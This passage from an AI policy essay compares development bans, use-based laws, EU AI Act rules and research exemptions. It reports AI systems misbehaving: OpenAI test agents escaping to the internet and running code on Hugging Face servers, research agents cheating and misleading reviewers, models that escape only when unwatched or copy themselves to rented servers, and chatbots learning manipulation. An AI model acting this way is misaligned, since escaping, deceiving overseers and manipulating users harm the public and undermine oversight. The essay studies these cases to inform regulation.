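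A ban on teaching and publishing would raise serious free-speech problems in the United States. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but they acknowledge that the constitutional question is unresolved. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. They also cite the old export controls on encryption. That precedent is less helpful, because in 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it added that national security can sometimes outweigh that protection. A rule against anything that "materially" advances AI would be much harder to defend in court than a narrow rule against publishing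 one specific method, which might survive.

Critics also fear that a government able to track researchers and control every large computer would abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that the measures could serve an authoritarian government, but they think the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it. Scher and colleagues also propose transparency, shared international control, and limits on each authority's scope. The secrecy of the restricted research would still make abuses harder to expose, since outsiders could not see what officials had prohibited or why.

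Enforcement may be the hardest problem. A country that acted alone would gain little, and Scher and colleagues themselves estimated that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months after an American halt. To enforce a treaty, they rely on the scarcity of people with the necessary skills, most of whom would obey the law, and on whistleblowers to report the rest. Automation weakens both safeguards, because if AI agents can do the work of hundreds of researchers, a secret project needs fewer people and inspectors have fewer to interview.

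## Regulating harmful uses instead of development

Governments that cannot reliably stop research could leave it alone and punish people who use AI to do harm. Of the five cases in the first section, a law against harmful use would apply only to the criminal who breaks into the water utility. The student, the safety team, the company with the training run and the company that posts a model for download could all continue their work. Supporters see this as the main advantage, while critics worry about what the two companies might do.

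### The case for punishing acts

The best-known advocate of this approach is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the firm, Perault (2025) observes that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no separate rules for making hammers. Perault says the internet developed the same way. Websites and browsers had to obey the law, but Congress put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email.

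A law against harmful acts avoids most of the drafting problems in the earlier sections. A prosecutor in a fraud case has to prove things like a lie and an intention to deceive, which courts have dealt with for centuries, and does not have to define a frontier model. Developers can use distillation to get below a compute threshold, but a fraud law applies whatever the size of the model, so it stays current when somebody finds a cheaper way to train one.

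Perault argues that existing laws on fraud, civil rights, competition and unfair business practices apply to AI because none of them exempts it. Prosecutors may need technical training, and agencies may need to share information. Perault thinks rules on development would add little protection and would burden start-ups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast with the firm's partner Martin Casado, adds that uncertainty about future rules already discourages companies from releasing open models.

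Perault's history leaves out drugs, which governments approve before anyone uses them, and aircraft designs, which they certify in advance. Governments tend to regulate production when one failure can kill hundreds of people, or when buyers cannot judge the danger themselves. The comparison with hammers therefore holds only if frontier models are not dangerous in either of these ways, which is what the two sides disagree about.

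a16z also has a financial interest, since it invests in the start-ups that would bear the cost of development rules. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* answers that the firm's funds last 10 to 20 years, so a boom in unsafe products would hurt its own investors. This answer is reasonable for products that disappoint their buyers, but weaker for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would have no connection to the company or its investors.

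The roadmap still suggests some oversight of development. A federal office would test models for abilities such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control, and developers of more powerful base models would disclose basic facts, including who built the model, when they released it and which languages it supports. None of these facts would reveal whether a model is dangerous. The roadmap also argues that AI adds no net risk of cyberattacks because it helps both attackers and defenders, but the risk would rise if attackers benefited more. If AI made attackers ten times as fast and defenders three times as fast, for example, more attacks would succeed.

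### Making attacks fail

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also oppose drastic restrictions on development, but for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose largest effects will take decades to appear. It recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. If a gang attacks a hospital's computers, a16z wants prosecutors to punish the gang, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want the hospital to be able to withstand the attack or recover quickly.

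The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* extended their argument in May 2026. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons could work because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argue, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps decide which research people could share. Even then, a single technical breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the restrictions.

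Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into defenses, including AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Their best evidence comes from software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

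Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also expects restrictions on a particular ability to weaken as that ability gets cheaper to reproduce. If the cost falls to a third each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that costs $140 million today will cost about $1.7 million in four years and $21,000 in eight. Toner calls the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare.

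The buffer may be short. Suppose a hospital chain needs 12 months to replace vulnerable equipment, and open-weight models gain the ability to hack it 3 months after the first closed model does. If the chain starts work when the closed model appears, its patients are exposed for 9 months. Delaying the open release by another 6 months cuts this to 3. Some restrictions on release can thus support resilience, and Toner favors limited ones for this reason. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that testing before release could give defenders more time, and they rank voluntary testing low on their scale of how extraordinary a measure is.

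The argument depends on how fast AI improves. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect abilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organizations will adapt more slowly, which will delay much of AI's effect on society. They call resilience the most neglected defense. They also report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers frontier AI agents produced when they tried to do open-ended AI research. This is evidence against the fastest forecasts. However, METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed suggests that AI can accelerate research without being able to do all of it. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organization to change its habits.

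Toner doubts that adaptation will be enough if several threats arrive within a few years, and does not apply the argument to AI that escapes human control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further. It disputes the 2025 essay's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals, among others.

Resilience has a practical advantage for legislators because its duties fall on people who are easier to identify than the developer of a "dangerous model". A law on DNA orders would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA, and would stop suspicious orders whether or not the customer had used AI. The law would still have to define a suspicious sequence, but biologists know much more about which sequences are suspicious than anyone knows about which training runs will produce a dangerous model.

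### How Europe bans manipulation

Existing criminal law doesn't cover every harmful use of AI, so legislators may still have to write new prohibitions. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the leading example. As passed in 2024, it bans eight practices, including social scoring and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They cover selling AI systems for these practices as well as using them, so even this leading example of a use-based law also regulates suppliers.

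The first prohibition concerns manipulation. A regulator has to establish three main things.

**Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognizes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earned it better ratings from people. One of its examples is a wellness chatbot that pushes users into dangerous amounts of exercise.

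**Distortion of behavior.** The technique must have the aim or effect of changing what people do by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Suppose a company tests a message on lonely users in which its companion app says it will be sad if they cancel. Of the users who see it, 9 percent buy a subscription, compared with 6 percent of those who see a neutral message. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about a third of the buyers in the first group would not have bought without the message, though nobody can identify them individually. A regulator could use the company's experiment to prove the effect, but would still have to show that the message impaired people's judgment instead of merely persuading them. The guidelines distinguish lawful persuasion by its openness and its respect for people's autonomy,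 but whether the app's message meets that standard is open to argument.

**Significant harm.** The distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, this harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but the guidelines give no figures. If 200,000 people each pay €480 a year for the companion app because of the message, the total is €96 million a year. A regulator could treat this as significant harm to a group or as a series of small losses to individuals, depending on how much weight it gives to scale.

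These guidelines run to well over a hundred pages and do not bind the courts. They help with obvious cases, such as a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to steal money, but fraud law already covers that example. A rule about use is therefore not necessarily clearer than a rule about development. The ban on inferring emotions at work specifies an activity and a place, so it is much easier to apply than the manipulation clause, which depends on what happened in somebody's mind.

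Article 5 is also not meant to cover most of the catastrophes in the American laws. None of the eight practices it bans involves helping someone build a biological weapon or losing control of a model. The EU deals with those dangers through duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, so it regulates both use and development.

### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, handles dual use differently. Factories need many toxic chemicals to make plastics, medicines and pesticides, so banning these chemicals would have shut down much of industry. If the treaty had banned only a list of known weapons, governments could have evaded it by inventing new ones.

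Instead, the treaty treats all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless someone intends them for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when a soldier loads it into a bomb to poison people.

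The types and quantities of chemicals at a factory make it harder for its owner to lie about their purpose. If a pesticide factory needs 5 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient each year and inspectors find 500, the owner has to account for the other 495.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, which determine what countries must declare and inspectors may examine, not what counts as a weapon. For example, a country must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a wartime poison gas now used to make plastics. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on none of the lists. The general purpose criterion already made it a chemical weapon, and member states added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

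An AI law could copy this separation by prohibiting anyone from developing, possessing or using an AI system to cause mass casualties, and separately listing the kinds of models that inspectors should examine, such as those that redesign viruses. A model's legality would not depend on whether it was on the list. This would avoid the main problem with S. 5493, in which the list of warning signs determines what is a crime.

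Limits on quantity would be much less useful for AI models, because anyone with one copy can make more at almost no cost. An inspector could instead check how much computing power is used to run the model. A laboratory that claims to study a hacking model on one server would have trouble explaining why it is running 10,000 copies that probe other companies' networks. But checking computing power would not help against an attacker who needs only one good answer about a pathogen.

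Purpose is also harder to assign to a general-purpose model than to a shipment of chemicals. The model's developer does not intend an attack or an escape from control, so a ban based on the developer's purpose would rarely apply to the companies that worry supporters of frontier regulation. It would apply to someone who trained a model specifically to design weapons. Such training is worth prohibiting, but it is only part of the danger.

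Inspectors also cannot verify that nobody has kept a copy of a banned model. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that the last chemical weapons stockpile declared by any member country had been destroyed. But a company that deleted a banned model in front of inspectors could still have a copy on another drive.

The Convention regulates purpose at every stage, from development to use. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile chemical weapons as well as to use them, so it is not a precedent for leaving development unregulated, either.

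### When punishment comes too late

Imprisoning an attacker after an engineered pandemic would not undo the deaths, and the threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to die. Supporters of use-based laws can reply that the police can act before anyone dies, because attempt, conspiracy and possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon are already crimes. This answers much of the objection, but only if the police discover the plan in time. A company that runs a model online may notice suspicious questions and report them, but nobody else sees what an attacker asks a model on a private computer.

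Laws on use are harder to enforce than laws on development because a government has to deter or catch a large number of unknown users, while only a few companies build frontier models and most of them would obey. This is a stronger objection than the claim that criminals ignore laws on use, which is true of every criminal law. Suppose 100 people would like to attempt an attack with an AI model. If criminal law deters or stops 90 of them, and safeguards on the model independently stop 90 percent of the rest, only one remains. The safeguards will probably work less well against the 10 people the law doesn't stop, because they are the most determined, but they will still add some protection beyond punishment.

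Nobody can recall published weights, which supports both regulating uses and regulating development. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* argues that policy has to deal with the consequences of misuse, because sophisticated users can turn to open models no matter what safeguards hosted models have. That is true of models already in circulation, but it is a weaker reason to let a company publish its next, more capable model, since the company can still decide not to.

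Legislators could also make publishers liable for helping criminals, but the effect would depend on what the law required a publisher to know or intend. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft, as Kapoor and Narayanan describe it, would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that required a person to have knowingly aided a crime, which protects chemistry teachers and librarians. A similar rule for AI would protect almost anyone who released a model publicly, since the publisher would not know which downloaders planned an attack.

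The hardest case is an AI system that does harm on its own. If a software agent steals money after its owner told it only to "raise funds", there may be no person with the guilty mind that most crimes require. a16z's roadmap says that AI must not shield anyone from liability, so a victim could sue the owner for negligence, and the court would ask whether the owner had taken reasonable precautions. If the victim also sued the developer, the court would have to examine how the company trained and tested the model, so it would still be judging development, but only after the harm had occurred.

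If an agent has copied itself to rented servers and nobody controls it, punishing or suing the last person who controlled it will not stop it. The harm could even begin during a developer's internal tests, before the model has any outside users. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and if they are right, there will nearly always be somebody to hold responsible. But if people can lose control of AI, a law that punishes only users will fail in the most dangerous cases.

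### Where development ends

People who agree that the law should treat AI use and development differently still have to define the boundary between them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, the predecessor of the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years while leaving them free to regulate use. a16z's roadmap recommends a similar division, with Congress leading on development and the states policing harmful uses.

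Press reports give two versions of the key phrase in the draft House bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* refers to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) refers to laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the second version to Section 121 of the draft.

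The two versions could give different results. For example, a state might forbid hospitals to use any model whose developer has not published its safety tests. This law regulates hospitals, so it would probably survive a ban on laws "specifically regulating" development. But its obvious aim is to make developers publish their tests, so a judge could reasonably find that it "targets" development.

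The draft would have exempted laws on the use or deployment of models, laws that apply to everyone, and ordinary lawsuits for damages. The table shows how these exceptions would apply to several kinds of state law. The results for the two California laws come from a document by Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call, and the others follow from the draft's reported wording.

| State law | Why it is hard or easy to classify | Probable result |
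|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data | It concerns how developers build models | Blocked |
| The part of California's SB 942 on watermarks in AI-generated content | It changes the model's product, but its purpose is to inform the public | Blocked |
| A ban on discrimination in hiring | It applies with or without AI | Allowed |
| A lawsuit over a carelessly designed model | It is an ordinary claim for damages, though a large award could change how companies build models | Allowed |
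| A ban on releasing a model without safety tests | Release is deployment, but testing is part of development | Unclear |
| A waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research | The company is using one model to develop another | Unclear |

The watermark rule shows how broadly "development" can be interpreted. A state might consider the rule consumer protection because it helps people recognize a fake photograph, but Trahan's office classified it as a regulation of development. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also finds that the draft raises important questions about how to distinguish development from deployment.

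The same document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the new national standards. Roll Call notes that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum of state protection into a federal maximum.

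A single national rule would spare developers from having to follow up to fifty different state rules. But if the compute used for frontier models kept doubling every six months, it would grow 64-fold in the three years before states could regulate development again. A state that discovered a new danger during that time would have to write a law about use, and then persuade a court that the law regulated use rather than development.

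## Research exemptions and how they fail

A law on AI development also covers research unless the law exempts it. Legislators can exempt an institution (such as a university), a purpose (science), an activity (safety testing) or a stage (the work before release). Each exemption depends on a different fact, which a company can sometimes arrange to qualify.

A company could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold in California and New York. Its researchers and thousands of AI agents would use the model every day to design better ones, but the company would never sell it or give customers access to it.

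### Exempting universities

New York's RAISE Act exempts institutions. Under the final amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the law does not apply to "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendments in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

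The company is not a university, so the clause does not protect it directly, but it could buy a model that a university had trained. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* explains that under the New York State Senate's 2025 version of the bill, anyone who received full rights to such a model would have become a "large developer" with all the usual duties. The 2026 text drops this rule and covers whoever "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which probably includes a company that commissioned the training. A company that bought the finished model might have no duties until it trained the model further.

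The exemption is also narrow. It does not cover nonprofit laboratories or independent researchers, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no academic exemption. These gaps hardly matter for training from scratch, which few universities could afford at this scale, but they could matter for fine-tuning. Under the reading of SB 53 described earlier, a laboratory that slightly modifies a very large downloaded model has trained a frontier model. Stanford's revenue is several billion dollars a year, so an experiment that cost about $140 in computing could make the university a "large frontier developer" that has to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

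### Exempting science

Under Article 2(6), the EU AI Act does not apply to a model or system if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody built it and put it into use. A company could argue that its model qualifies because it does nothing but research.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, considers this argument weak. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory preamble, treats "product-oriented research" separately from science, and using a model to help build the company's next product is product-oriented research. Kwon and Casper (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

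The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance per year. It puts work to develop a product or scale up its production in a separate category. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study that fault would count as scientific research, while improving a company's main training process would not.

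In its defense, the company could cite Pistillo, who points out that the Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and that EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. A project's purpose can also change. If the model finds a new learning method while working on a theoretical question, the company may build it into a product a month later. Article 2(6) probably doesn't exempt the company, but a regulator would have to prove what the researchers intended, mostly from the company's own records.

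### Exempting tests and reports of flaws

Exempting an activity can protect safety work wherever it happens. Under New York's law, a company does not "deploy" a model by sharing it with outsiders if the main aim is "developing or evaluating" it. An outside auditor can therefore examine the model before the company has published a transparency report. But the exemption also covers "developing", so the company could share its model with any number of contractors who help to improve it without deploying it.

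This clause protects the company more than the tester. Someone who tests a system without an invitation and finds a flaw may lose their account or be sued for breaking the terms of service. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But a later administration can withdraw that policy, and the policy does not stop a company from suing. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to support independent researchers who test AI systems.

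A House amendment proposed in June 2026 would let companies cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. They could exchange information about AI security risks, and they could agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first notified the Attorney General in writing (House Rules Committee, 2026).

### Exempting everything before release

The company's best chance of avoiding regulation is an exemption based on a model's stage of development. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Whether the company can rely on this exemption depends on whether using a model internally counts as either.

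Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers developers that put AI *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo argues that the Act can still cover internal use. A company that connects its model to software tools and servers has built a system, and supplying that system for its own use in the Union counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, the model inside the system then counts as placed on the market.

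The same recital exempts models from these duties if they are used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The company would reply that its research fits this description, and a regulator would answer that the research is essential to the company's next product. An American company might avoid the argument by keeping the system, the staff who use it and its output outside Europe. The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each case individually. Sergey Lagodinsky, a legislator who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

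New York and California require a public transparency report when a company deploys a model, so the company never has to publish one for a model it uses only internally. If its revenue exceeds $500 million, it still has to cover internal use in its risk plan and send the state a summary of any assessment of the resulting risks, normally every three months. It must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper found that neither law defines "extensively".

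They also found that each company decides which changes to a model are large enough to report. If 60 daily updates each improve a model by 1 percent, the model ends up 82 percent better, though no single update looks substantial. A company that sells nothing may have too little revenue for most of these duties to apply. It would still have to report serious incidents, but New York's penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers.

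Harm can occur while these exemptions still apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, weeks after OpenAI staff first saw test models reach the open internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the EU's duties for the riskiest models begin when a model is placed on the market, and that OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model that it never released.

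Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could argue that the escape turned a laboratory test into a real-world one. But nobody had planned a real-world test, and a court might hesitate to treat an accident as one. A drafter could avoid this problem by making the exemption depend on whether a model is contained rather than whether it has been released. The exemption would then have ended when the models first reached the internet, before the attack on Hugging Face.

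### When a ban covers safety research

Closing these gaps with a broad ban on automated AI research, for example, could stop work that makes models safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much of that work AI agents can do. The study covered ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests, and used small open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

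For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote it up. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. On each test, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

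Raising a result from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests, which penalizes uneven progress. For example, a method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one test and 4 percent on another would score 16 percent, although the ordinary average is 34 percent. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

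For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed methods, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The study also doesn't show that agents can do safety research whose success is hard to measure.

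These agents automate AI research, which is one of the warning signs in S. 5493, so their work could be illegal under that bill even though it made every target model safer. Most of the exemptions above would not reliably protect it. Anthropic is not a university, and although the experiments on small open models look like science, Chen and colleagues also had agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial product. That training was valuable safety work, but it was also product-oriented research. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, close to the released model's 72 percent.

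An exemption for "safety research" would cover both experiments, but a company could abuse it. If the company replaced the safety tests with programming tests, it could use much the same setup to search for ways to make models more capable. Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Supporters of a ban therefore have reason to worry about the agents, whatever task the agents are currently doing.

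The score that automated research agents try to raise is written in code, so inspectors could check it directly, which they can't do with a human researcher's purpose. A law could exempt automated research that is scored only on listed safety failures, and withdraw the exemption if the resulting models become significantly more capable. Inspectors would have to read the code, not just the agents' descriptions of it. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

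### How export controls caught security researchers

The best-documented case of a threat definition that covered safety work by mistake and was later fixed comes from computer security. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about forty countries, including the United States and most of Europe, to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software" to restrict companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma, which sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

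The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside. That describes spyware, but also most exploits, the working attacks that researchers write to prove a flaw is real.

The drafters tried to spare researchers by not controlling intrusion software itself. They controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and the "technology" for developing it. But in export law, technology includes technical information, so a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw could require a license.

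The arrangement already exempted published information and basic scientific research, but neither exemption helped much. Careful researchers report a flaw only to the manufacturer until it is fixed, so the report isn't published information, and fixing a product is a practical aim, so the work isn't basic research. Read literally, the rules let a researcher publish an attack without a license but might require one to warn a foreign manufacturer privately.

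In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a license to export the controlled items to any country except Canada. It would generally have refused licenses for products that included or supported attacks on previously unknown flaws. American export rules treat sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in the United States as an export to that colleague's country, so two engineers in the same office might have needed a license to discuss a flaw.

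The department received almost 300 comments. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses, because the rule could cover its engineers' emails, bug reports and conversations. Security companies said the rule would restrict the tools they use to test customers' networks and slow the exchange of information during an attack. Other countries had already adopted the 2013 wording, and in September 2015 HP withdrew as sponsor of a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate flaws in phones, citing the difficulty of getting licenses in Wassenaar countries.

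The Commerce Department did not adopt its proposal, and in 2016 the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. They work by consensus, so a repair took until December 2017. They exempted two activities from the controls on technology:

- "Vulnerability disclosure", which means finding, reporting or analyzing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, in order to get it fixed.
- "Cyber incident response", which means sharing necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

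In describing intrusion software, they also changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which fits an attacker's equipment better than a defender's. The new exemptions work because they specify the act, the recipient and the aim. A student and a large company get the same protection without having to prove that their work is science.

The United States published its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. It lets companies export most of these items without applying for a license. The exemption does not cover embargoed countries, most government customers in countries such as China and Russia, or anyone who the exporter has reason to know will use the item on a system without its owner's permission. Researchers can still report flaws to private companies in China. Microsoft objected that people would have to find out whether a foreign contact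 worked for a government before sharing details, but the Commerce Department kept the restriction.

More than eight years passed between the original 2013 wording and a working American rule. Security researchers had the support of rich companies, and the United States never enforced the 2013 wording against them. AI safety researchers might fare worse under a criminal ban that took effect immediately. The controls also did not end the spyware trade. During these years, the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments under licenses from Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar controls. The revised definition covered less legitimate work, but no definition could stop officials from licensing sales they wanted to allow.

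### Comparing the remedies

The table applies four remedies to the company with the internal model, the safety agents, and a researcher who reports a flaw.

| Remedy | Company with an internal model | Agents that make small models safer | Researcher who reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow license | Needs approval for its research | Legal if the license covers their task | Needs a standing permission, since applying takes too long |
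| Registration | Officials learn that the model exists | Legal after filing a form | May lose anonymity |
| Size limit | Covered, whether or not it sells the model | Exempt if the limit counts only the new training | No protection if the flaw is in a large model |
| Safe harbor with a reporting duty | Protected only if it reports escapes | Protected if they follow the conditions | Protected |

A license can be a standing permission with a list of exclusions, as in the American export rule. An AI law could similarly permit automated research on listed safety failures without requiring an application, and require individual approval for research that makes frontier models more capable. Individual approval is practical for a few large projects, but not for the thousands of daily exchanges that Google described.

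**Registration.** New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement every two years with their owners, addresses and contacts. Officials will learn from it which companies to ask about internal models, but not which models exist. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. REACH, a more useful precedent, exempts product-oriented research from full registration for five years if the company notifies the EU's chemicals agency of the substance and quantity. Regulators could likewise require AI developers to list every internal model above a threshold, with its training compute and the date employees first used it.

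A limit on training compute would apply to the company but not to the safety agents' experiments. At the rate assumed earlier, 30 minutes on one chip is about 7 × 10^17 operations, so 1,601 such runs would total about 1.2 × 10^21, well below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty's controls on training begin. But the limit would also exempt a small model that redesigns viruses, and it would not restrict how much a company uses a large model once it is trained.

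Legislators could set a separate limit on use, which would also define "extensively". Five agents working for 48 hours on each of ten failures use 2,400 agent-hours. A company that runs 1,000 agents continuously uses 8.76 million agent-hours a year. A threshold of one million would separate the two by a wide margin, but officials would have to revise it because faster agents would do more in each hour.

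**Safe harbors with reporting duties.** A safe harbor protects people from punishment if they meet stated conditions. American pilots who break a flight rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days, if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits this immunity with helping to make commercial aviation safe, and contrasts it with the FRONTIER Act. That bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but would give officials no power to demand documents or testimony about the incident.

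A duty to report every escape may also encourage developers to train models that try to escape only when nobody is watching, as *Congress moves at tech pace* suggests. Immunity for prompt reports would weaken this incentive but not remove it, since a report can still embarrass a company. Employees may therefore be the best source of information about escapes that a company prefers to hide. The FRONTIER Act would let them report an escape to the government, but it does not prohibit the company from firing them for it.

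## How vague wording becomes a rule that is too weak or too sweeping

Every threshold and exemption contains words that somebody has to interpret. Vague words create doubtful cases, and the rest of the law determines who loses them, and so whether the law is too weak or too sweeping. The outcome depends on the penalty, on whether a company or a person faces it, and on who has the burden of proof (the duty to convince the decision-maker), because that side loses any case that the evidence can't settle.

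S. 5493 forbids systems with characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two imaginary laws could use that phrase with opposite results.

The first law fines a company up to $1 million for selling a model with such a characteristic, and the state has to prove that the model has one. A company expects to earn $200 million from its new model. Its lawyers argue that "could lead to" means a direct and probable path, and find experts who agree. If the state has a 5 percent chance of winning, the expected fine is at most $50,000. Even the maximum fine would be only 0.5 percent of what the company expects to earn. The company has little reason to read the phrase cautiously, and a competitor that did so would lose sales.

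The second law uses the same phrase but makes developing such a system punishable by 20 years in prison. The graduate student from the first section wants to test a method that speeds up learning, which, like any general improvement, could lead to superintelligence. A lawyer puts the chance of conviction at 5 percent, the same as the company's chance of losing. The expected sentence is therefore one year in prison, for an experiment that might produce one conference paper. The student picks another topic, so no court ever rules that the experiment was legal, and the next student gets the same advice.

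In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernandez expects companies' own lawyers to do much of this interpreting, mapping the gray areas of a ban and advising their clients how to get around it. Hernandez also argues that the prospect of prison gives people a strong reason to avoid coming close to breaking the law. That is a good argument for severe penalties when the ban is clear, but when it is vague, they mostly drive away cautious people, whom legislators have the least reason to fear.

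| | Government has to prove danger | Developer has to prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small fine for a company | Companies read the words narrowly, and the rule is weak | Large companies do the paperwork; small ones may give up |
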